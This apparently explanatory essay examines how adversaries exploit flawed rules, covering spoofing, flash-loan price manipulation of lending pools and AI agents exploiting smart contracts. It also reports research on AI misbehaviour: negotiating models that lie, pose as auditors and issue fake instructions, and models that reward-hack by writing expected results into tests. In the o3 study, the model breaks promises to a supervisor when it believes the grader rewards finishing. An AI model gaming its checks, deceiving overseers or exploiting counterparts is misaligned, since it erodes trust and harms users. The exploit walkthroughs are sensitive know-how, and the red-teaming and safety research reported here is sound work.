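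By then other traders knew that LTCM would have to buy back US Treasury bonds, so a trader seeking to exploit this would have bought first. Cai (2003), in *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, looked for such trading in the records of the Chicago market for Treasury bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the bonds later. The records conceal names, so Cai identified one firm whose customers made huge purchases around the dates of the margin calls and treated their orders as LTCM's.

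Market makers, who trade on their own account with whoever wants to buy or sell, tended to buy one or two minutes before this firm's customers did. For each extra contract these customers bought, market makers had bought about 0.15 contracts one minute earlier, compared with 0.03 for other customers. In the first half of 1998, market makers had not traded ahead of this firm's customers.

The market makers made unusual profits until the rescue and then lost more than they had gained. This fits the model, because the rescue removed LTCM's need to buy, so anyone who had bought in advance no longer had a forced buyer to sell to. Most of this trading was probably legal, since a market maker may act on what other people's customers appear to be doing, and the brokers who handled LTCM's own orders showed no sign of trading ahead of those orders. Cai (2009) later used the milder term "anticipatory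 trading" in *Trader Exploitation of Order Flow Information During the LTCM Crisis*.

Cai's evidence covers one market, and LTCM had lost 44% before its letter leaked. MacKenzie offers another explanation for the losses, which doesn't require predatory trading. LTCM's success had attracted imitators, so by 1998 many banks and funds held similar positions. In July the owners of Salomon Brothers, Meriwether's former employer, closed its US arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly, which lowered the value of everyone else's. After the Russian default, nervous managers and investors forced other funds to sell too, and each sale caused losses that led to more sales.

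Meriwether said afterward that the trades other people knew about caused the trouble, while those they didn't know about recovered quickly. This fits both explanations, since the well-known trades were also the ones that others had copied. The purchases one or two minutes ahead are harder to explain by imitation. Most likely, crowded positions and the Russian default crippled LTCM, and predatory trading made its escape more expensive.

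### Orders that nobody means to fill

On an electronic exchange, traders can see the order book, a list of how many contracts others are offering to buy or sell at each price. Many trading programs compare the two sides, and may sell if far more contracts are on offer than buyers want, because this suggests the price will drop. This works as long as the people who place orders intend to trade.

Suppose the order book shows 3,000 contracts on each side. A trader adds orders to sell another 2,000 at prices slightly above the market. The book now shows 5,000 contracts for sale and orders to buy 3,000, so some trading programs sell. The price falls, and the trader buys at the lower price and cancels the 2,000 orders. This is called spoofing. The false orders cost the trader almost nothing if nobody accepts them, and buyers will not reach them until they have taken every cheaper offer.

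Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, exploited market rules for years with E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes one of his programs, which placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved all of them with it, typically within half a second. Sarao switched it on 3,653 times, and other traders filled all or part of only 90 of its 19,888 orders. The price fell by slightly more than one step on average while the program ran, and Sarao made at least $9.7 million from it.

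Another of Sarao's programs exploited the exchange's rule that orders at the same price were filled first come, first served. Anyone who increased the size of an order went to the back of the queue. This is a small penalty for an honest trader, but Sarao wanted to be last, so whenever a large enough order arrived behind his own, the program added one contract to his.

He also adapted to the people he was fooling. In 2009 he told a programmer that he needed to vary the size of his orders, or others would notice and the spoofing would be "pointless".

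### Sarao and the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it within the next fifteen minutes. Shares in the consulting company Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back, and no news explained either swing.

Regulators published their report that October. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis at 2:32 p.m. in an already nervous market. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a commissioner at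 one of the two regulators wrote that there was "no one culprit". Sarao's name came up only in 2015, when the US futures regulator charged him, alleging that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash (CFTC, 2015).

On the day of the crash, Sarao ran the first program for more than two hours. Its orders reached 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of everything on offer. He switched it off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall, but placed other false orders until 2:45. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that he "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" and created artificial prices that day. The court cited the regulators' view that such an imbalance was one of several causes of the crash, but it did not find that Sarao caused the crash.

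Those findings come from a settlement in which Sarao admitted them and agreed not to dispute them publicly, so they were never tested at trial. The court treated his 2010 conduct as price manipulation and applied the anti-spoofing provision, which took effect only in July 2011, to his later trading.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined the E-mini order book to the nearest millisecond and found little or no connection between order imbalances far from the current price and later price changes. They think the nervous market and the fund manager's sale are enough to explain the crash. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a role for Sarao, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the firms' programs were using.

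The size of the price movements favors the view that Sarao did not cause the crash. His program usually lowered the price by about one step, while E-minis fell nearly 5%, or more than 200 steps, in the worst few minutes. He could earn millions from spoofing without being able to crash the market, although spoofing unusually long and heavily on a day when traders were nervous may have had a larger effect than usual. If one man in London could have caused the crash, the market would have been more fragile than its designers believed.

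### Lenders that take a price from one pool

On blockchains, people often trade through a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price by a formula. The most common kind keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The price is the ratio of the amounts, so a token costs $1,000 in a pool that holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000.

Suppose a lending program accepts these tokens as collateral, values them at the pool's current price, and lends up to 75% of that value. Ignoring fees, an attacker who spends $1,000,000 in the pool gets 500 tokens. The pool is left with $2,000,000 and 500 tokens, which keeps the product the same and raises the price to $4,000. The lender then values the attacker's tokens at $2,000,000 and lends $1,500,000 against them. The attacker never repays the loan and makes a $500,000 profit.

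The lender can lose more than the attacker gains. If the token is still worth $1,000 elsewhere, other traders will sell tokens to the pool until its price returns to $1,000. The lender is left with collateral worth $500,000 against a loan of $1,500,000. Of that $1,000,000 shortfall, the attacker has gained $500,000 and the traders who restored the price have made the rest.

The same attack loses money on a small scale. If an attacker spends d in a pool that holds y dollars, and the lender lends a share c of the collateral's value, the profit is

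d × [c(1 + d/y) − 1].

This is positive only if d/y is greater than 1/c − 1, which is one third when c is 75%.

| Spent in the pool | New price | Loan | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,210 | $82,500 | loss of $17,500 |
| $333,333 | $1,778 | $333,333 | zero |
| $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $1,500,000 | gain of $500,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $9,000 | $4,500,000 | gain of $2,500,000 |

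Someone with $100,000 would have found nothing worth exploiting. For a while, only people who already had a lot of money could exploit the flaw, and they had to be willing to risk that money because another trader could step in between the purchase and the loan.

Flash loans removed both obstacles around 2020. A blockchain carries out either every step of a transaction or none of them, so a program can lend a stranger millions without collateral if the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the loan along with every other step. The attacker can borrow $1,000,000, buy the tokens, take out the second loan, repay the first and keep the profit before anyone else can trade. The lender's rule had not changed, but anyone who could write such a transaction could now exploit it.

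In February 2020 an attacker used this method on the lending platform bZx. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and spent 900 of it to more than double the price of a token designed to be worth one dollar. The attacker then spent about 3,500 ether on more of the tokens elsewhere, at close to the normal price. bZx accepted all the tokens as collateral at the inflated price and lent the attacker about 6,800 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept roughly 2,400 ether, worth over $600,000.

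A lender can protect itself by averaging prices over time or across several markets, but this does not help much if the token trades thinly everywhere. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used about $10 million, without a flash loan, to raise the token price of Mango Markets, a trading platform, more than tenfold in under an hour. He then borrowed about $110 million against his paper gains. He said publicly that he had used the platform as its designers built it, and later returned about $67 million. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024. A judge threw out the verdict in 2025, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he told the platform anything false.

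### AI agents that rob contracts

Someone still has to read the code to find such a flaw, and the code of many blockchain programs is public. Xiao and colleagues, who estimated the profit from scanning new contracts, also tested AI agents on 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent had up to an hour with a simulated copy of the blockchain and started with a million units of its currency, so, like an attacker with a flash loan, it would not have been stopped by a shortage of capital. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

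The models may have read about many of those attacks during training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 it could fairly attempt, for $3.7 million. A year earlier, agents had exploited 2% of such contracts, for about $5,000.

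Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money, so the total is a poor guide to a typical contract. The scan of new contracts, in which GPT-5 barely covered its costs, gives a better idea of profit than the total does, because every contract in the test had a known flaw.

Skill also affected how much the agents took from the same flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 emptied every pool that traded the faulty token. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its value. The value depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time.

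### Do markets learn from small losses?

Small losses sometimes reveal flaws in market rules that nobody found in advance, and people then change the rules. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, was working with exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the resulting rule, a five-minute halt after a 10% move. After the early flash loan attacks, many lending platforms stopped relying on a single pool for prices.

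People learn from a loss only if they notice it and understand the cause. Sarao's first program earned him about $2,650 each time he used it. The traders who lost that money could easily have blamed a slightly worse price on bad luck. He was active on more than 800 days, and the authorities did not charge him until almost five years after the flash crash.

Everyone with the same flaw also has to learn the lesson. bZx had lost money to a different flash loan attack days before the one described above. Eight months later, an attacker took tens of millions of dollars from another platform, Harvest Finance, by distorting pool prices.

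A more basic difficulty is that an adversary chooses how large a loss to cause, whereas accidental losses come in all sizes. The attacker in the table has no reason to begin with a small theft that would warn the lender. Since the gain depends on how much money a contract holds, a patient attacker does better to wait until it holds more.

A real theft within days of Xiao and colleagues' scan showed that waiting is risky when an attacker has rivals. When many attackers of similar ability compete, the first loss tends to come early and be small, just as a forced seller loses less to many predatory traders than to one. An attacker far ahead of the others can wait more safely, so small losses give the least warning about the most capable adversary.

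A loss that ruins the victim comes too late for the victim to learn from it, even if everyone notices. Losing 3.7% of its assets was enough to ruin a fund that had borrowed as much as LTCM. Others may still learn from the failure if it doesn't ruin them too. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that unwinding LTCM could have caused large losses for firms that had never dealt with it.

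Somebody must also be able to change the rule in time. In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that software companies can repair a flaw quickly, while human institutions change much more slowly. Some blockchain contracts have nobody to repair them. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from the developers of one faulty contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other.

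## How do AI agents fare when the other side profits from their mistakes?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as placing an order, as well as write. When an agent buys, sells or negotiates for somebody, the other party can look for flaws in it, just as traders look for flaws in an exchange's rules. Many security tests of agents work through a prepared list of attacks, but a seller who wants a better price has no reason to stick to a list. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested agents against an opponent that kept using whichever tactics earned it more money. They call the method profit-driven red teaming, after the red teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

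### An opponent that improves by earning more

The opponent and the agent under test, called the target, play a game of up to ten turns. On each turn a player can send any message and make a formal move, such as an offer. Wang and colleagues used four games:

- Ultimatum bargaining: the players divide 100, and each has a cost of 30 to cover. If they fail to agree, both get 0.
- First-price auction: each player submits one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to either of them. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid.
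- Bilateral trade: the opponent haggles with the target over a day's rental of a computer chip. The rental is worth 80 to the opponent and costs the target 40 to provide.
- Provision-point game: a project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each secretly commits a contribution and gets it back if the total falls short.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the opponent throughout, and only its written instructions changed. In each of five rounds, a search program wrote three variants of each set of instructions, tried them in several games, and kept the four sets that earned the most. Nobody gave the opponent a list of attacks or graded its messages. The researchers then compared the original instructions with the best ones, in 20 games each, against six fixed targets.

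In ultimatum bargaining, a deal leaves 40 to share after both players have covered their costs. If the opponent makes more than 40, the target has accepted a loss it could have avoided by refusing the deal. The last column of the table gives the results of a repair described below.

| Target | Opponent's average profit before the search | After the search | Target's average result after the search | Target's average result once repaired |
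|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, all six models split the money almost evenly, so a tester would have rated them about the same. Afterward, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, accepted an average of 5 out of 100.

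The opponent's average of 39.10, just under 40, is misleading because it makes GPT-5.2 seem to have held out. Whenever the players reach a deal, their results add up to 40, and the averages for the other five targets do too. For GPT-5.2, the averages add up to 26, which is what 13 deals and 7 failures to agree would produce. If that is what happened, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 on each deal by accepting roughly 10 out of 100. Its opponent was a copy of itself whose only advantage was a better set of instructions.

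The search raised the opponent's profit in all 24 combinations of game and target. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for the shared project every time, although it valued the project at only 70. GPT-5.2 gave away less, but its opponent's profit still rose from 16.5 to 31.30 in the shared project game and from 17.85 to 36.75 in the chip rental game.

The opponent learned some ordinary hard bargaining tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer, mentioning a cheaper supplier, or asking for the lowest price the target would take. It also learned to lie. It posed as an auditor or test administrator, invented penalties for haggling, and claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares. Wang and colleagues stress that the opponent did not rely mainly on the familiar tricks for overriding a model's instructions, though the distinction is blurry because their catalog of its messages includes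 quite a few fake instructions. Still, a filter for such tricks would miss a lie about a deadline.

### Repair by written rules

To repair a target, the researchers gave it the records of its worst games and had it write a short list of rules for itself, which they added to its instructions. GPT-OSS-120B went from an average loss of 25 to a gain of 7, and GPT-5.2 from a loss of 13.10 to a gain of 9.30.

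Most of the improvement could have come from rejecting offers. A target that rejected every offer would score 0, which would account for 25 points of GPT-OSS-120B's 32-point improvement. None of the repaired models came close to the 20 points that an even split would bring. The games also make refusal unusually easy because the target knows exactly what it would lose from a deal, while an agent buying a used car for someone may not.

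A more serious limit is that the repaired targets faced the same opponent as before, with the same instructions. KataGo's defenses also stopped the adversary they were built against, but failed once that adversary was retrained. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that repaired targets did well against a new search in most settings, while a minority needed further rounds of repair, but give no figures.

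### Simulated markets and a real shop

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which shopping agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. In one experiment, a dishonest business advertised itself with invented awards, fake reviews, or rumors of food poisoning at its competitors. It also tried prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent would read. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to any of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

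All the models, however, favored the first offer they received, taking it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting lies, always took the first in some conditions. This habit is harmless when all offers are equally good, but a seller who knows about it can answer quickly and charge more. The benefit to customers also fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of 3, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Sonnet 4. A seller might exploit this by creating many listings.

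No seller in the simulation did either of these things, because neither side learned from earlier purchases. The false advertising was a fixed test, meaning that the testers chose its inputs in advance. Sonnet 4.5's good result is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against an adaptive adversary, which studies a particular system and changes its attack in response.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent with real money and customers who adapted to it. For about a month in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Employees immediately tried to make the model misbehave. Its ordinary safety training worked, in that it refused to help with harmful substances, but employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free snacks. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed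 out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

In Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had almost no weeks with a loss after the company installed newer models, gave them better tools, and made them check costs before quoting a price. The shop now handled honest customers well, but dishonest ones could still fool it. After one employee reported an invented vote count, the agent announced that staff had elected a colleague as the shop's chief executive. Anthropic also invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the shop in their newsroom, and they found several ways to get things for free.

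A second agent supervised the first but didn't help much. It approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots, as identical spare computers fail on the same input.

### Losses that nobody notices

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the weaker Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizable given the median price of $12.

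The participants didn't notice the difference between the two models' deals. They gave them average ratings of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one.

Nobody designed this market to be hostile, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the prices it got. This is surprising given that, in Wang and colleagues' results, a change of instructions tripled the opponent's profit against one target. The difference may be partly because the employees guessed once at what would work, whereas Wang and colleagues' search tried dozens of versions and kept the best. The employees also had little reason to defraud their colleagues.

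### One hostile agent in a group

Developers often split a task among several agents, one of which may turn hostile, for example if an attacker tampers with it. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five groups of agents for jobs such as booking travel and writing software. They gave one member a secret goal from a list of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting the user's files. The hostile agent could not take the action itself, so it had to persuade another agent to do so while appearing to do its normal job.

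Each agent in a group took a turn as the hostile one, and an attack counted as successful if it worked from at least one position. Success rates ranged from 40% in groups running the Chinese model Qwen3 to 82% in groups running Meta's Llama 70B. A hostile agent that could talk to its colleagues usually did better than a fixed command to ignore all previous instructions, which succeeded 64% of the time with Llama 70B.

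More capable models often had worse results. The rate was 62% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for GPT-4.1, and Nöther and colleagues conclude that better models are more vulnerable. But the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its victims, so a better model also meant a more persuasive attacker. The experiment cannot separate that effect from a change in the victims' vulnerability. Qwen3, which its makers trained to reason step by step, is an exception to the pattern, since the rate for its predecessor was 71%.

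A monitoring agent that read the group's messages and stopped anything suspicious gave partial protection, reducing the success rate by 63% for Mistral but by only 27% for GPT-4.1.

The same researchers later got better results by including an attacker in the design process. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes a system in which one model designs a group of agents and another tries 25 ways of corrupting a member. The designer sees the five most damaging attacks and revises the group, and the attacker starts again. Another model rates safety from 1 to 5 (safest). The original travel-booking group scored 4.89 in the worst five of 25 ordinary runs, but 1.66 under the five strongest attacks. The final version scored about 3.8 under attack.

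Many of the final designs required three agents for any risky action: one to request it, one to draft it and one to approve it. The designs also resisted the earlier list of harmful actions, which the attacker had not used during the design process. The success rate of those attacks on the travel group fell from 56% to 17%.

This is stronger evidence than the repair by written rules, because each new design faced a new search for attacks. But the attacker, Qwen3-32B, was a weaker model than the designer, GPT-5.1, and real attackers may have the better model. Most designs also became much less safe with more than three hostile members, when the attacker often controlled a majority. Preparing for more hostile members also lowered the quality of ordinary work. When the system planned for three, the personal assistant it designed scored 1.5 out of 5 on this measure, compared with 3.4 when it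 planned for one.

### Training in a world that does not react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) traces such failures to how companies build AI. Developers train models on previously collected text and human ratings, then test them on fixed sets of questions, none of which change in response to the model. After release, people, organizations and other programs adjust to what the model does, some of them without meaning harm. The paper calls the result "self-undermining" because the more a system exploits a pattern in its training data, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

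A shopping agent can illustrate the mathematics. Suppose that in its training data, first offers are as good as later ones, and accepting one immediately saves time worth $1. If the agent immediately accepts a share θ of first offers, the data predict an average gain per purchase, in dollars, of

J_train = θ.

Now suppose that sellers notice and add 3θ dollars to their first offers. The real gain is

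J_deploy = θ(1 − 3θ).

As θ increases, J_deploy changes at the rate

(1 − 3θ) − 3θ.

The first part is the benefit of accepting more first offers at today's prices, and the second is the cost of the sellers' reaction. The total becomes negative once θ exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point, further training raises the predicted gain but lowers the real one. According to its training data, an agent that always takes the first offer should gain $1 per purchase, but it loses $2.

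The proof by Trivedi and colleagues has the same two parts. They assume that others respond in their own interest and that these responses hurt the system, then show that a strong enough response outweighs the direct benefit. This proves that a system can undermine itself, but not that this is common. Some responses help the system, as when users learn to write clearer requests.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable system could predict how others will react and plan for it. They argue that releasing a powerful system creates situations with no precedent in its data, that people may react to the prediction itself, and that there are too many participants to model. Those are good reasons not to expect perfect prediction, but a system may not need it. The shopping agent only has to work out that sellers will charge more if it never compares prices, and it would then do best by stopping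 at one sixth.

### Do hostile users make models safer?

People try to trick public AI models every day, and companies use these attempts to improve the next version. One could therefore argue, against Trivedi and colleagues, that the world does react during training, with a delay of a few months. Their description fits a single round of training better than a series of rounds.

Project Vend partly supports this reply. Anthropic rewrote the shopkeeper's instructions after the first phase, and the losses mostly stopped. But Anthropic reports that employees had grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks, so part of the improvement came from a change in the customers' behavior. Reporters who were new to the shop had not tired of asking.

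If experience with hostile users protects models, it should help most against the kinds of misuse that chatbot users have tried for years. Nöther and colleagues see signs of this, but their figures are mixed. Averaged over the eight models they tested, the hostile agent succeeded about 61% of the time with offensive content, a familiar problem, and 79% with hidden advertising, a newer one. But it succeeded only 56% of the time with deleting files, which is also a newer problem.

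A company can also learn only from attacks that someone attempts and that it notices. The participants in Project Deal could not tell when a weaker model had cost them money. Most people who trick a chatbot have little to gain. A free bag of chips does not justify an automated search for the best lie, but a large purchasing budget might. Trivedi and colleagues similarly note that the lack of catastrophes so far may reflect how little today's systems can do and how few people rely on them for anything important.

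GPT-5.2 is the most direct evidence against the reply. OpenAI had about three years of experience with public chatbots when it released the model, yet five rounds of searching produced an opponent that could persuade it to accept roughly 10 out of 100. OpenAI has since released stronger models that may bargain better, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped to find the flaws in PHP. Repeating the search against each new model would show whether the opponent needs more rounds to make the same profit.

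## What if the adversary is the AI system being trained?

People cannot check every answer an AI model gives during training, so developers rely on automated checks, such as a suite of tests for a program, a grader that scores each attempt, or a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, including any kind of bad answer that a check overrates. Training therefore acts as an unintended search for the check's errors, with the model in the place of the outside attacker.

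Even a very simple system can find such errors. In 2016 OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, today's models routinely try to get better test scores by writing the expected results straight into a program or training on the test data.

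### FAR AI's argument

FAR AI, a research nonprofit that took part in the attack on KataGo, set out what this could mean for AI safety in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It calls the AI that acts in the world the main system, and argues as follows:

1. Helpers are machine learning systems, and a moderately well-funded adversary can exploit any current machine learning system that does something difficult.
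2. The main system is under pressure to exploit its helpers, because it scores higher if it does.
3. Safety plans that depend on helpers will therefore fail.

The evidence that helpers are exploitable comes from a decade of attacks on image classifiers and, above all, from attacks on the Go program KataGo. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs, which are built to withstand an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit. The essay concedes that more capable systems are often more robust, and it sets a low bar for success. It would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick them into giving away 10% more in a trade. The essay gives a 20% chance of meeting that bar before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of meeting it only afterward, and a 35% chance of never meeting it. These odds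 are subjective, but they imply an 80% chance that helpers will still be vulnerable when people most need them.

How much pressure there is to exploit a helper depends on what the developer uses it for. The essay rates five approaches, again subjectively:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
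| AI helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns to match the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools examine the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation looks fairly safe because the main system gains little by fooling anyone. But it only reaches about human performance, so a developer who wants more has to use a riskier method.

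People can watch for exploitation and correct the reward model during training, which works if they notice in time. But the main system may find errors faster than people can correct them, or training may lead it to exploit the people instead. In a 2017 experiment, for example, a robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

The conclusion that the plans will fail is the weakest part of the argument. Companies have trained assistants with reward models for years, and the assistants became more useful. An exploitable helper does serious harm only if training goes far enough to exploit its errors, so a developer could stop before then. The essay also suggests denying the main system access to any helper it doesn't need for training, and using several helpers of different kinds. Both should help, but networks often share errors, so the helpers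 may fail together.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Whether a developer can stop in time depends on how the harm grows, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people to score the "true" quality of each answer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the true quality as they went.

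The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers away from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this number, the true quality followed

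R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). For an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

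The small reward model's own score rises from row to row, so someone who looked only at that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, they found R(d) = d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β. Quality again rises and then falls, but over a longer distance.

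Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Half of any gain in the score is real, however high the score goes, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. For quality to drop, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, longer answers may always be better in ordinary data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. The original model rarely gives such extreme answers, so errors about them are latent flaws that do little harm until optimization searches for high scores.

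One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, the small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge". Given 100, it gave its highest score to an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the large model scored much lower. Given 30,000, it gave its highest score to an answer about a pothole, which the large model also scored above the sponge. The large model, which stood in for human judgment, evidently had errors of its own that this experiment could not measure.

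Larger reward models had a smaller β, which supports the hope that better helpers are harder to exploit. A larger main system did not reach the peak sooner, although FAR AI's argument might suggest it would. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of main system and considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the formulas might break down once models could do so.

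### Does more feedback fix it?

Later work found the same pattern in training methods that use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional human feedback helps. They proved, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

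σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons between answers, σ the spread in quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01, and people have made 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 7.6, so the most that optimization can gain is 3.9, and a K above 7.6 does not raise this limit. With a million comparisons the limit is 4.45. Ten times the work has raised it by 14%.

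In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best quality grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The square root of a logarithm fitted only slightly better than a plain logarithm, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The theorem also assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance. If they collect new ones as the main system changes, they can target the errors it is currently exploiting. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final quality. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

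### Models that take the grader into account

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat program to distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, as the boat program did. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it, which the boat program did not do because it had no concept of a score. A model that could cheat on a test, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well for as long as it expects a competent grader.

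Good behavior looks the same either way, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

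| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. The model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and the leadership's wishes had much less effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

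Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

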